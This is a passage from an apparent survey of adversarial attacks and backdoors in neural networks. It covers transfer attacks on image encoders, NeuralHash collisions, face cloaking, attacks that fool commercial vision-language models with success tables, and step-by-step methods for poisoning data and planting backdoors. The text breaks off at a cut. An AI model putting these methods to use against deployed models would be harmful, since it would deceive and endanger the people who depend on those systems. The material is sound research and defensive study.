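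Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Pixel changes also fooled other networks, with similar or slightly lower success. Activation changes fooled the networks under attack but seldom worked on others, except occasionally at the first layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much.

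A feature adversary combines elements of both attacks, since the attacker changes pixels but chooses the target inside one network. In the idealised pair of networks, an image that matched the guide in the first would also match it in the second, because Q⁻¹ maps equal vectors to equal vectors. But other networks rarely assigned Sabour's images to the guide's class. Real networks must therefore differ by more than a rearrangement of the same representation, at least on altered images.

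### Why several substitutes work better than one

The same difficulty affects attackers who want a particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples built on a single ImageNet network almost never kept their target label on another. Their solution was to attack several networks at once. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives it, the attacker minimises

−log(Σ αᵢJᵢ(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

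where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i gives to the target class, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty for changing the image.

Suppose an attacker weights two networks equally. The first network gives one candidate image a target probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01, so the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Both networks give another candidate 0.8, so its loss is 0.22. An attacker with only the first network would choose the first candidate, but one minimizing the combined loss would choose the second. The reason for combining networks, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), is that an example that fools every model in a group is more likely to fool one outside it.

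A simplified calculation shows why attacks transfer better when they are computed from several substitute networks instead of one. Suppose every network's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. The cosine between two networks' gradients is then 0.1. Averaging the gradients of nine substitutes preserves the shared part but shrinks the private part to length 1, because the private parts point in unrelated directions. The cosine between this average and the gradient of an unseen tenth network is 0.22, so an attack of the same size is more than twice as effective as one computed from a single substitute.

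Liu and colleagues tested their adversarial images on Clarifai's commercial service. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and they didn't query it to train a substitute. In slides presenting the paper, Gao (2017) reports that 57 per cent of the images built on one network received labels unrelated to their true content, compared with 76 per cent of those built on the ensemble. When the attackers aimed for a specific label, 18 per cent of the images built on the ensemble received one close to it. Attackers later used ensembles to build poisons for victim models they couldn't inspect.

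### Fragile patterns in the data

Ensembles exploit weaknesses that separately trained networks share. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and others proposed that networks share these weaknesses because of the data. In their view, images contain patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse, and networks learn them because training rewards accuracy, whether or not a person would use them.

Suppose each of 10,000 pixels has an average brightness of +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign identifies the class 97.7 per cent of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.04 towards the other class reverses the pattern and cuts the classifier's accuracy to 2.3 per cent. Another model trained on the same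 data would probably learn the same pattern, and the attack would then transfer to it.

The best-known test of the idea trains a new network on adversarial images with labels that are deliberately wrong to a human eye. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, the picture is labelled "cat". According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), a network trained this way learns to classify ordinary images correctly. The adversarial changes must therefore contain something that also helps to classify ordinary images.

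### Ignoring too much

Jacobsen and others propose another explanation, excessive invariance, which means that networks ignore differences that matter. A feature adversary fits this description when compared with its guide, because the two images show different things but have nearly the same representation. It also shows the opposite fault when compared with its source, because a trivial change to the source has moved the representation a long way.

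Some invariance is unavoidable when a layer has fewer activations than the input has values. A linear map from 154,587 colour values to 4,096 activations has at least 150,491 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting the output. But the nearly identical results at Conv2 and Norm2 in the trained network show that the number of dimensions doesn't predict how well the attack works. A useful theory of invariance must also specify which input differences don't affect a network's activations.

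### Features in superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, small changes can move representations because of how networks store what they have learned. Here, a "feature" is a single property, such as the presence of fur, that corresponds to a direction in the representation. Networks may store more features than the representation has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. This interference does little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.

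Suppose a network stores evidence for four classes in two dimensions. Classes 1 and 3 share one dimension and point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. The score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), class 1 has the most evidence and the highest score, 0.7 compared with 0.4 for class 2.

An attacker now lowers x₁ and x₄ by 0.08 and raises x₂ and x₃ by 0.08, which changes the input to (0.72, 0.68, 0.18, 0.12). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but it scores 0.54 and class 2 scores 0.56, so the network gives the wrong answer. Half of the effect came from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which is irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2. If the network had four separate dimensions, the same change would have left class 1 ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

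Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on a task of this kind, in which the right answer is always the class with the most evidence. They derived the most effective change from the network's weights, and it was nearly parallel to the changes that projected gradient descent found, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples.

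The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between models. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that those features interfere less with each other. When the researchers made the inputs independent, networks with different random starts settled on different arrangements, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When they correlated the inputs in pairs, the rate rose to 33 per cent. A pattern of correlation across all the classes led the networks to almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

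The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final one and predicted, from the final weights alone, how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and at 0.16 when it had ten. Some of this correlation comes from the method itself, because the scores are computed from the narrow layer and an attack has few directions to choose from when that layer has two dimensions. The two-dimensional networks also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3 per cent for the wider ones. The researchers found a similar effect without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which reduced the number of effective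 dimensions in the representation.

Gorton and Lewis tested the relationship between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip when the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference on average.

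Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure of superposition for ResNet18, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-size network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a representation using a small number of active features. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, as they expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 for images altered by single-step attacks and 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent.

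Better reconstruction also fits the theory of fragile patterns, because a network that has stopped using those patterns has fewer features to store. That would make its representation easier to reconstruct and reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels. They propose that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from.

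The two theories still attribute the weakness to different causes. In the task that Stevinson and colleagues designed, all the evidence is genuine, so the weakness must come from how the network stores it. In the example with 10,000 faint pixels, the classifier stores only one feature and is still fragile, so superposition can't be responsible. Either cause is enough by itself, and a large network could easily have both. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

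### What adversarial training changes

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* repeats the feature-matching attack on adversarially trained networks. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and a reduced version of it, both with and without adversarial training.

The altered image again looked almost unchanged with the ordinary network, but with the adversarially trained network it came to look like the target, the image whose representation it was meant to match. This resemblance also appeared when the search started from random noise or when the target's class was absent from the training data.

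The researchers then limited how much they could change the starting image. They could match the target closely on the ordinary network under a tight limit. On the robust network, they couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. Even when the limit prevented a good match, recognisable parts of the target appeared in the image.

Misleading gradients can make an attack fail, but they are a less likely explanation here because the same search succeeds on the robust network when larger changes to the image are allowed. It succeeds by drawing the target into the image, so the gradients evidently contain useful information. The failure with smaller changes still doesn't prove that no closely matching image exists near the source.

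The experiment also qualifies what Sabour and colleagues found with random weights. Both ResNet-50 models have the same architecture, but the attack works much better on the one with ordinary training. The architecture may make representations easy to manipulate by default, but training can make them harder to manipulate.

The improvement is consistent with all three theories. Adversarial training could discourage fragile patterns, make the network respond to differences it used to ignore, or reduce interference. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one factor in a full-size network while holding the other two fixed.

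Sabour's untrained networks are harder for the theories to explain. They had learned neither predictive patterns nor a way of packing features together, yet the attack moved their representations almost as easily as those of trained networks. The input's many dimensions probably matter, but the linear calculation is too simple to account for the close match at FC7. None of the theories clearly predicts that fine-tuning Caffenet on visual styles would make FC7 difficult to match but leave the class scores easy to manipulate. Stevinson and colleagues show how the transfer rate between small networks can rise from 5 to 98 per cent, but nobody has used their account to predict the 54 per cent that Sabour and colleagues measured between large networks.

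## Attacks on image encoders and closed multimodal models

A classifier uses an image's representation to choose from a fixed list of labels. Other systems compare the representation with stored ones or pass it to another network. These systems have no fixed labels for an attacker to target, so an attacker who wants a particular result has to control the representation itself, as Sabour's matching objective does. Many products also share the same few encoders, so one altered image may work against several products, and a backdoor planted in an encoder could also affect several.

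### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that should barely change when someone resizes or compresses an image. A service can compare the hashes of users' images with those of known illegal images. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which was meant to run on users' devices and check photographs for known child sexual abuse material before they reached iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and tested it in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*.

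NeuralHash uses an encoder to turn the image into a representation z of 128 numbers, then multiplies z by a fixed matrix B to get 96 numbers, y = Bz. The hash keeps only their signs, with a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one. Each bit therefore records which side of a plane the representation lies on.

For example, suppose the representation has two numbers and the hash has three bits, with

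y₁ = z₁, y₂ = −z₁ + 2z₂, y₃ = z₁ − 4z₂

An image at (0.6, 0.2) gives y = (0.6, −0.2, −0.2), so its hash is 100. A target image at (3, 2) gives y = (3, 1, −5), so its hash is 110. If an attacker moves the first image to (0.5, 0.3), its y becomes (0.5, 0.1, −0.7) and its hash becomes 110, the same as the target's. The altered image is slightly further from the target than before, 3.02 instead of 3.00. Forcing two hashes to collide is therefore easier than matching a whole representation.

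To force a collision, Struppek and colleagues minimised

(1/96) Σ max(0, −yᵢsᵢ)

where sᵢ is +1 if the target's bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Only wrong bits contribute, so the loss reaches zero when every sign is right. Another term penalised visible changes to the image.

They hashed 20,580 pictures of dogs to stand in for the secret database, then altered 10,000 other images to match any of the dog hashes. The attack succeeded for 90.81 per cent of the images. Each image only had to match whichever dog hash was already closest, which is easier than matching one chosen in advance. The largest change to any colour value in an image averaged about 40 levels out of 255, four times the limit Sabour and colleagues mostly used. Many of the altered images had patches of colour, some conspicuous.

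Several people had already published programs that produced NeuralHash collisions. Apple could hardly prevent this, because a system that runs on users' devices gives attackers access to the encoder and its gradients. Struppek and colleagues warned that someone could send innocent people harmless-looking images that the system would flag. The sender would need hashes from the real database, which Apple supplied only in encrypted form, but could compute some of them from illegal images they already had.

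The experiment covered only the hash computation. Apple's design also required a minimum number of matches, a second hash on its servers and human review before it reported anyone. Compression might also undo some collisions. Moderate JPEG compression changed about 2 per cent of the bits, or roughly two out of 96. The researchers stopped each attack as soon as the hash matched, which left at least one bit close to flipping back. They note that an attacker could make the hash more stable by pushing the image further past each plane.

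Preventing a match was easier than forcing one. Struppek and colleagues made hard-to-see alterations that changed at least one bit in the hash of every image they tried. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

### Stored faces

Face recognition systems also compare representations, as in the LOTS experiments. Rozsa and colleagues found that some faces were easier to disguise than others. They suggest that a face close to the average needs a smaller change than a distinctive one because it is already near many other faces.

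*Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) applied Sabour's objective to two common face recognition tasks: identification, in which the system searches its stored representations for the person in a photograph, and verification, in which it decides whether two photographs show the same person. Feature adversaries fooled the verification system more effectively than examples aimed at a classifier's labels.

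Massoli and colleagues also built a detector that measures, at 16 points in the network, the distance from an image's representation to a typical representation of each of 500 people. A small classifier then examines all 8,000 distances. Although trained only on attacks aimed at the label, the detector also caught feature adversaries. This may be because an altered face looks like one person early in the network and another later on, even though it looks normal at the layer the attack targets. Sabour's reconstructions from early layers are consistent with this, since they still resembled the source.

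Fawkes, a free tool released in 2020 by researchers at the University of Chicago, uses the same manipulation to protect privacy. Before posting photographs online, a user runs them through Fawkes, which makes small changes, called a cloak, that move the photographs' representations towards another person's. If a company collects the photographs to build a face database, it stores a misleading representation of the user, and a later, unaltered photograph should fail to match. Cloaking is a form of poisoning because it alters the stored references instead of the image being recognised.

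Suppose a person's uncloaked photographs have the value 0 along one direction in the representation space, and their cloaked photographs have the value 10. The system matches any photograph within 6 of its stored average for that person. If it has only cloaked photographs, the average is 10 and a new uncloaked photograph, at 0, doesn't match. If half the collected photographs are uncloaked, the average falls to 5 and the person is recognisable again. The person is also recognisable if the company switches to an encoder in which the cloak moves the photographs by only 1.

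Fawkes's developers reported strong protection against the commercial services of the time. In 2021 Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and others tested Fawkes and LowKey, a similar tool, and found that newer encoders could recognise people from photographs cloaked against older ones. They also found that a company with access to the cloaking tool could train an encoder to resist it. Users can't update the cloak on a photograph that someone has already copied, so the protection has to work against every later encoder.

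### Closed vision-language models

In a typical vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into representations, a small network converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model answers questions about the image. If an attacker alters a photograph of a car so that its representation matches that of a dog, the language model may well describe a dog.

The encoders inside commercial models are usually secret, so attackers use open ones as substitutes. The most common choice is CLIP, a family of encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar representations, so the target can be either an image or text. The attacker alters an image until its CLIP representation is close to the target's, then sends it to the closed model, relying on the attack to transfer.

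AttackVLM introduced this approach in 2023, using CLIP and a related model, BLIP. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AttackVLM found matching a target image more effective than matching a target caption. When Li and colleagues tried AttackVLM on newer commercial models, it succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts on GPT-4o and at most 1 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

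Li and colleagues noticed that failed attacks spread their changes almost evenly over the image, with little recognisable detail from the target. Their own method, M-Attack, takes 300 small steps. At each one, it crops a random part of the altered image, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then adjusts the pixels to increase

(1/m) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(crop of altered image), fⱼ(target))

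where the fⱼ are m open encoders, here three versions of CLIP, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The target can be the whole target image or a crop of it. No colour value may move more than 16 levels out of 255 from the original.

M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 95 per cent of attempts, Gemini 2.0 in 78 per cent and Claude 3.5 in 29 per cent. Matching whole images instead of crops brought the altered image closer to the target in the open encoders, but it transferred worst of all the variants. An attacker who can't inspect the victim model may therefore do better with a looser match that holds for many parts of the image than with a closer one that depends on quirks of the open encoders.

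Later attacks match more of what the encoders compute. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes O-Attack, which uses the same three CLIP encoders but matches several late layers instead of only the last. It also draws the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. During the search, it switches off random units and penalises images that match well in some encoders and crops but poorly in others. Removing the captions cut its average success rate on six models from 81.4 to 64.2 per cent, so text is a useful additional target, even if it is a poor replacement for an image. Each attack takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

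IAU-FOA, the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), also matches parts of images. It divides each image's local representations into ten clusters and uses optimal transport to pair the clusters of the altered image with those of the target. Suppose each image has only two clusters, and the target's are a dog and the grass around it. Cluster A of the altered image has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the grass, and cluster B has 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing A with the dog and B with the grass gives an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the reverse, so the attack favours the first pairing and tries to increase its similarities. It puts less weight on clusters that have no good match.

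Jia and colleagues also vary the brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact set of pixel values. In a test on 100 image pairs, leaving out these variations lowered the average success rate from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent, and leaving out the clusters lowered it to 69.2 per cent.

The table gives the main results at a limit of 16 levels. In each case a language model scored the similarity between two descriptions, and the attack succeeded if the score reached the threshold.

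| Study | Threshold | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, M-Attack | Above 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5: 29% |
| Nie and colleagues, O-Attack | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, IAU-FOA | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% |
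| Jia and colleagues, IAU-FOA, August 2026 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |

O-Attack averaged 77.1 per cent across ten leading commercial models. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0 per cent across six, and 66.7 per cent across the five newer ones tested in August.

These results contrast with Sabour's, in which other networks rarely gave an altered image the guide's label. The newer attacks use several encoders and allow larger changes, and the victims' representations may also be more similar to the substitutes'. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with two open vision-language models by measuring whether the networks treat the same images as similar. Some late layers agreed closely, though the best agreement wasn't always at the last layer. They couldn't test the closed models this way because those models' representations are hidden.

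### How much the success rates mean

Researchers judge an attack by asking the victim model to describe both the altered image and the target. A language model, GPT-4o in Jia and colleagues' experiments, then scores how similar the two descriptions are. A score of 0.5 is supposed to mean that they share a main subject. This scoring seems to produce few false positives, because the weakest attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison succeeded only 0.1 per cent of the time on average.

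Success rates depend heavily on the threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) raised it to 0.9, and its own attack's success rates fell to between 3.3 and 15.0 per cent on models from the same three companies. That test may be too strict, since two good descriptions of one picture can differ in many details. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled each target with several keywords. M-Attack made GPT-4o mention at least a quarter of a target's keywords in 82 per cent of cases, at least half in 54 per cent and all of them in 13 per cent. A successful attack usually conveys the target's main subject but not the whole scene.

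Question answering relies less on a judge's opinion. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original images and measured how often the answers exactly matched a reference answer. O-Attack reduced this rate from 50.3 to 12.1 per cent. This shows that the models often failed to identify what was in the original images, but not that they answered as if they were seeing the target images.

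The perturbation limit also inflates the headline success rates. Sabour and colleagues found that changes above 10 levels became visible on their images, and most of these studies allow 16. With a limit of 8, O-Attack's average across six models fell from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. At the same limit, M-Attack still succeeded against GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time by its looser threshold, but only 5 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5.

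Jia and colleagues chose several of IAU-FOA's settings by measuring success on the same six commercial models that they used in the main comparison, so the attack was not developed entirely without feedback from its targets. The final attack's average success rate was 85.5 per cent on the 100 image pairs used to choose those settings, compared with 75.0 per cent on 1,000 pairs. The August test is more informative because it used five models that had not been used for tuning.

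Those five models are the newest in any of these studies, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer ones since. Past upgrades have had mixed effects. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked small OpenAI models whether altered images and captions matched. One attack fooled two versions of GPT-4.1 about 69 per cent of the time, but fooled two versions of GPT-5 only 33 and 47 per cent of the time. Anthropic's newer models were fooled more often. M-Attack's success rate rose from 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 to 42.8 per cent on Claude 4.6 in Nie's test, even though that test used the same three encoders and a stricter threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2 per cent for its own attack on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7.

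More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64 to 70 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning offers little protection because it happens in text, after the same vision components have processed the image.

Compression weakens the attacks only slightly. Jia and colleagues processed the altered images in six ways before sending them to the models, again using 100 pairs. The table shows the average success rates on six commercial models for IAU-FOA and MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison.

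| Processing | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a learned compression method | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned method that tries to restore the clean image | 38.2% | 58.7% |

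A simple median filter works almost as well as the learned methods, but IAU-FOA still succeeds more than half the time against all of them. A median filter also removes fine detail, which could make small text harder for the model to read. Jia and colleagues didn't test resizing. Their source images were only 224 pixels square, so it is also unknown how well the attack would work on a large photograph that the service then shrinks.

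## What a backdoor attacker controls and where the backdoor is planted

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker looks for an input that an honestly trained model gets wrong, and usually has to search again for each new image. A backdoor attacker instead chooses a trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, and makes the network learn a response to it before the owner puts the network to use. The same trigger then works on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't need gradients, a substitute model or queries.

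Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, describe adversarial examples as bugs in honestly trained models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes those bugs, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and respond to them. They compare their work with an earlier attack on stop signs, which computed special sticker patterns to fool an honestly trained network, whereas a backdoor attacker can use any sticker, including an inconspicuous one.

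A backdoor attacker needs some influence over how the model is made. The attacker could control the training run or a few entries in the training data, or be able to alter a finished model or an encoder that other people build on.

### Running the victim's training

Gu and colleagues begin with a user who can't afford to train a network. The user sends an architecture and a training set to a contractor, who returns the parameters. The user then tests the network on examples the contractor has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough.

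A malicious contractor can change the data, the labels and the training settings, or even write the parameters by hand. They can't change the architecture, so they can't simply attach a second network that watches for the trigger. The network the user asked for has to do both jobs. To achieve this, the contractor:

1. copies a random share of the training images and adds the trigger to the copies;
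2. gives the copies whatever labels the backdoor should produce;
3. trains on the enlarged set, changing the training settings if necessary.

This attacker poisons the training data but can also change the training settings, which makes them much more powerful than an outsider who can only add examples. In some experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and the number of images per training step before the network learned the backdoor.

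For MNIST digits, one trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered digits and raised the error on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network add one to every digit, so that it read a 3 as a 4. This worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered digits, and the error on ordinary digits was 0.48 per cent, slightly below the 0.50 per cent of a network trained without the backdoor.

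The attackers then trained a detector for US traffic signs on 8,612 images. The attack was meant to make the detector classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger about the size of a Post-it note was present.

| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
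| Yellow square as trigger | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture as trigger | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture as trigger | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy would satisfy most users, but a user who checked each class separately might become suspicious, because accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though this was a single photograph.

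The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when someone reuses the network. The victim downloads a backdoored network trained on US signs, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean signs, better than the 72.7 per cent for a network built from a US network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the backdoor-free one.

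To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their incoming weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1 per cent, 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor, which is the drop reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent. The attacker could no longer choose which errors the trigger caused, because those neurons had not fired while the victim's new layers were being trained, and the layers' response to them was largely accidental.

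### Adding a few examples to the training data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker with far less control. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters, has seen none of the training data, and can add only a small number of labelled examples to it. This might be an insider on the team that collects photographs for a face recognition system at an office entrance.

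The simplest attack uses one photograph as the key. The attacker makes five copies, changes each colour value by a random amount of up to 5 levels out of 255, and labels the copies with the name of an employee who has access to the building. Chen and colleagues tried this on a set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In each of ten trials, the trained network identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the chosen employee. Its accuracy on clean images was between 97.50 and 97.85 per cent, against 97.83 per cent without poisoning.

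This backdoor only works for near-copies of one photograph. To let anyone in, the attacker needs a pattern that can go on any face. One way is to blend it into the whole image:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where x is the photograph, k is the pattern and α (alpha) sets its strength. If a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 200 in the pattern, an α of 0.02 changes it to 102 and an α of 0.2 changes it to 120. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, where people might inspect it, and a stronger one at test time. With 115 poisons containing a cartoon cat at 2 per cent strength, a 20 per cent blend at test time fooled the network in 83 per cent of cases. A pattern of random noise is harder to see, so the attacker can use it at 20 per cent strength in training. A 50 per cent blend at test time then succeeded 97.43 per cent of the time, again with 115 poisons.

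An attacker can't blend noise into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses. After they added faint purple sunglasses to 57 training photographs, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with fully visible sunglasses at test time. With large black-framed glasses, however, 57 poisoned photographs produced a success rate of only 7.25 per cent. All the pairs they tested exceeded 90 per cent only when the number of poisoned photographs reached 577.

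Results varied more when five volunteers wore two pairs of real glasses and posed at five angles. For each test, the poisons included photographs of the other four volunteers and digitally edited faces. With sunglasses, 40 poisons were enough for two volunteers to succeed at every angle, while the other three still failed at some angles after 200.

The 57 poisoned images would make up more than a tenth of the images with the target's name, since an average person in the dataset had fewer than 470 images, even though they are only about 0.01 per cent of the full 600,000. Chen and colleagues trained on 90 images of each person at a time, so about ten of the target's 90 would be poisoned. Someone looking through the target's folder would have a fair chance of noticing photos of other people. Later attackers addressed this by using poisoned images with correct labels.

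The attacker still has to know what kind of images the system uses and which name to attach to the poisons. Chen and colleagues made most of their poisons from a separate part of the same face dataset, so the poisons matched the training images in source, cropping and alignment. Knowing the network doesn't matter much, because the poisons aren't optimised against any model, and nearly any network that learns from the data can learn the link between the glasses and the name.

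A clean encoder protects against some backdoor attacks better than others. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a public face network, freezing every layer but the last and training that one on poisoned data. The sunglasses attack now needed 1,154 poisoned examples to reach 95.12 per cent success, but the random noise pattern needed only 11 to reach 99.86 per cent. The frozen layers evidently made the noise pattern easier to tell apart from faces, even though nobody had trained them to recognise it.

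### Altering a finished model without its training data

Many developers publish a trained network but keep the data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed how an attacker could download such a network, add a backdoor, and publish the altered version. The attacker has every parameter but none of the training data, so they have to make a replacement for it. They also let the network determine what the trigger looks like:

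1. Choose the shape and position of the trigger, such as a small square or a logo in one corner.
2. Choose a neuron in a middle layer, preferring one with large weights connecting it to the layer before.
3. Adjust the pixels inside the shape by gradient descent until they activate that neuron as strongly as possible. The result is the trigger.
4. For each class, start from an average face and adjust it until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. These images replace the missing training data.
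5. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron. Each artificial image keeps its own label, while a copy with the trigger gets the label the attacker wants.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is 0.1 for a plain logo and 10 after they optimise the logo's pixels. In this example, retraining raises the weight from the neuron to the target class from 0.5 to 1. This increase adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the target's score when the trigger is present, but only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when the neuron is nearly inactive. A modest change in the weights can therefore produce a large response to the trigger with little effect on ordinary inputs.

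The choice of neuron strongly affects how well the backdoor works. Liu and colleagues selected one neuron by its weights and another at random. Optimisation raised the first neuron's value from 0 to 107 but left the second at 0. The backdoor worked on 91.6 per cent of triggered images from the original dataset when built on the first neuron, and on 47.4 per cent when built on the second. In a separate comparison, aiming the trigger at an inner neuron worked on all of these images, while aiming it directly at the target's output worked on only 18.7 per cent.

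They attacked networks for several tasks. In the table, "new data" means inputs from outside the network's original dataset.

| Task | Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs | Success with the trigger, original dataset | Success with the trigger, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Recognising spoken words | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Estimating age from a face | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
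| Judging the attitude of a sentence | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

They also altered a network that steers a car in a simulator, using a roadside billboard as the trigger. The steering error rose from 0.018 to 0.393 when the billboard was in view, and the car left the road.

The trigger is easier to see than Sabour's changes. In one set of tests on the face network, a square trigger worked on 98.8 per cent of images from the original dataset when it was opaque, but on only 36.2 per cent when it was 70 per cent transparent. At 70 per cent transparency it still worked on 91 per cent of new faces, probably because the network had no strong response to people it had not been trained to recognise.

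Liu and colleagues' attack on the face network took about 5,230 minutes on a laptop, or more than three and a half days. Making the artificial training data took 5,000 of those minutes. This timing doesn't support their claim that the attack can alter a very complex model within a day. The attack on the speech network took about seven hours. Both attacks still take little time compared with training a large network from scratch.

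This backdoor also becomes less precise when the victim reuses the model for another task. Liu and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the age network to recognise gender. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 76.2 per cent, almost the same as for a network built from the clean version. With the trigger, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, not far above chance, but the attacker could not choose the network's answer.

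### Planting the backdoor in a shared encoder

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with a "latent backdoor". The attacker alters a "teacher", a public network that other people adapt into "student" networks by training new final layers. The backdoor targets a class that the teacher doesn't have. For example, an attacker could take a face network that doesn't recognise Elon Musk and prepare it so that its students mistake anyone with a certain tattoo for him. The backdoor does nothing until someone, such as Tesla, builds a student that includes Musk.

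Since the teacher has no label for the target, the attacker links the trigger to the target's representation instead. The attack has five steps:

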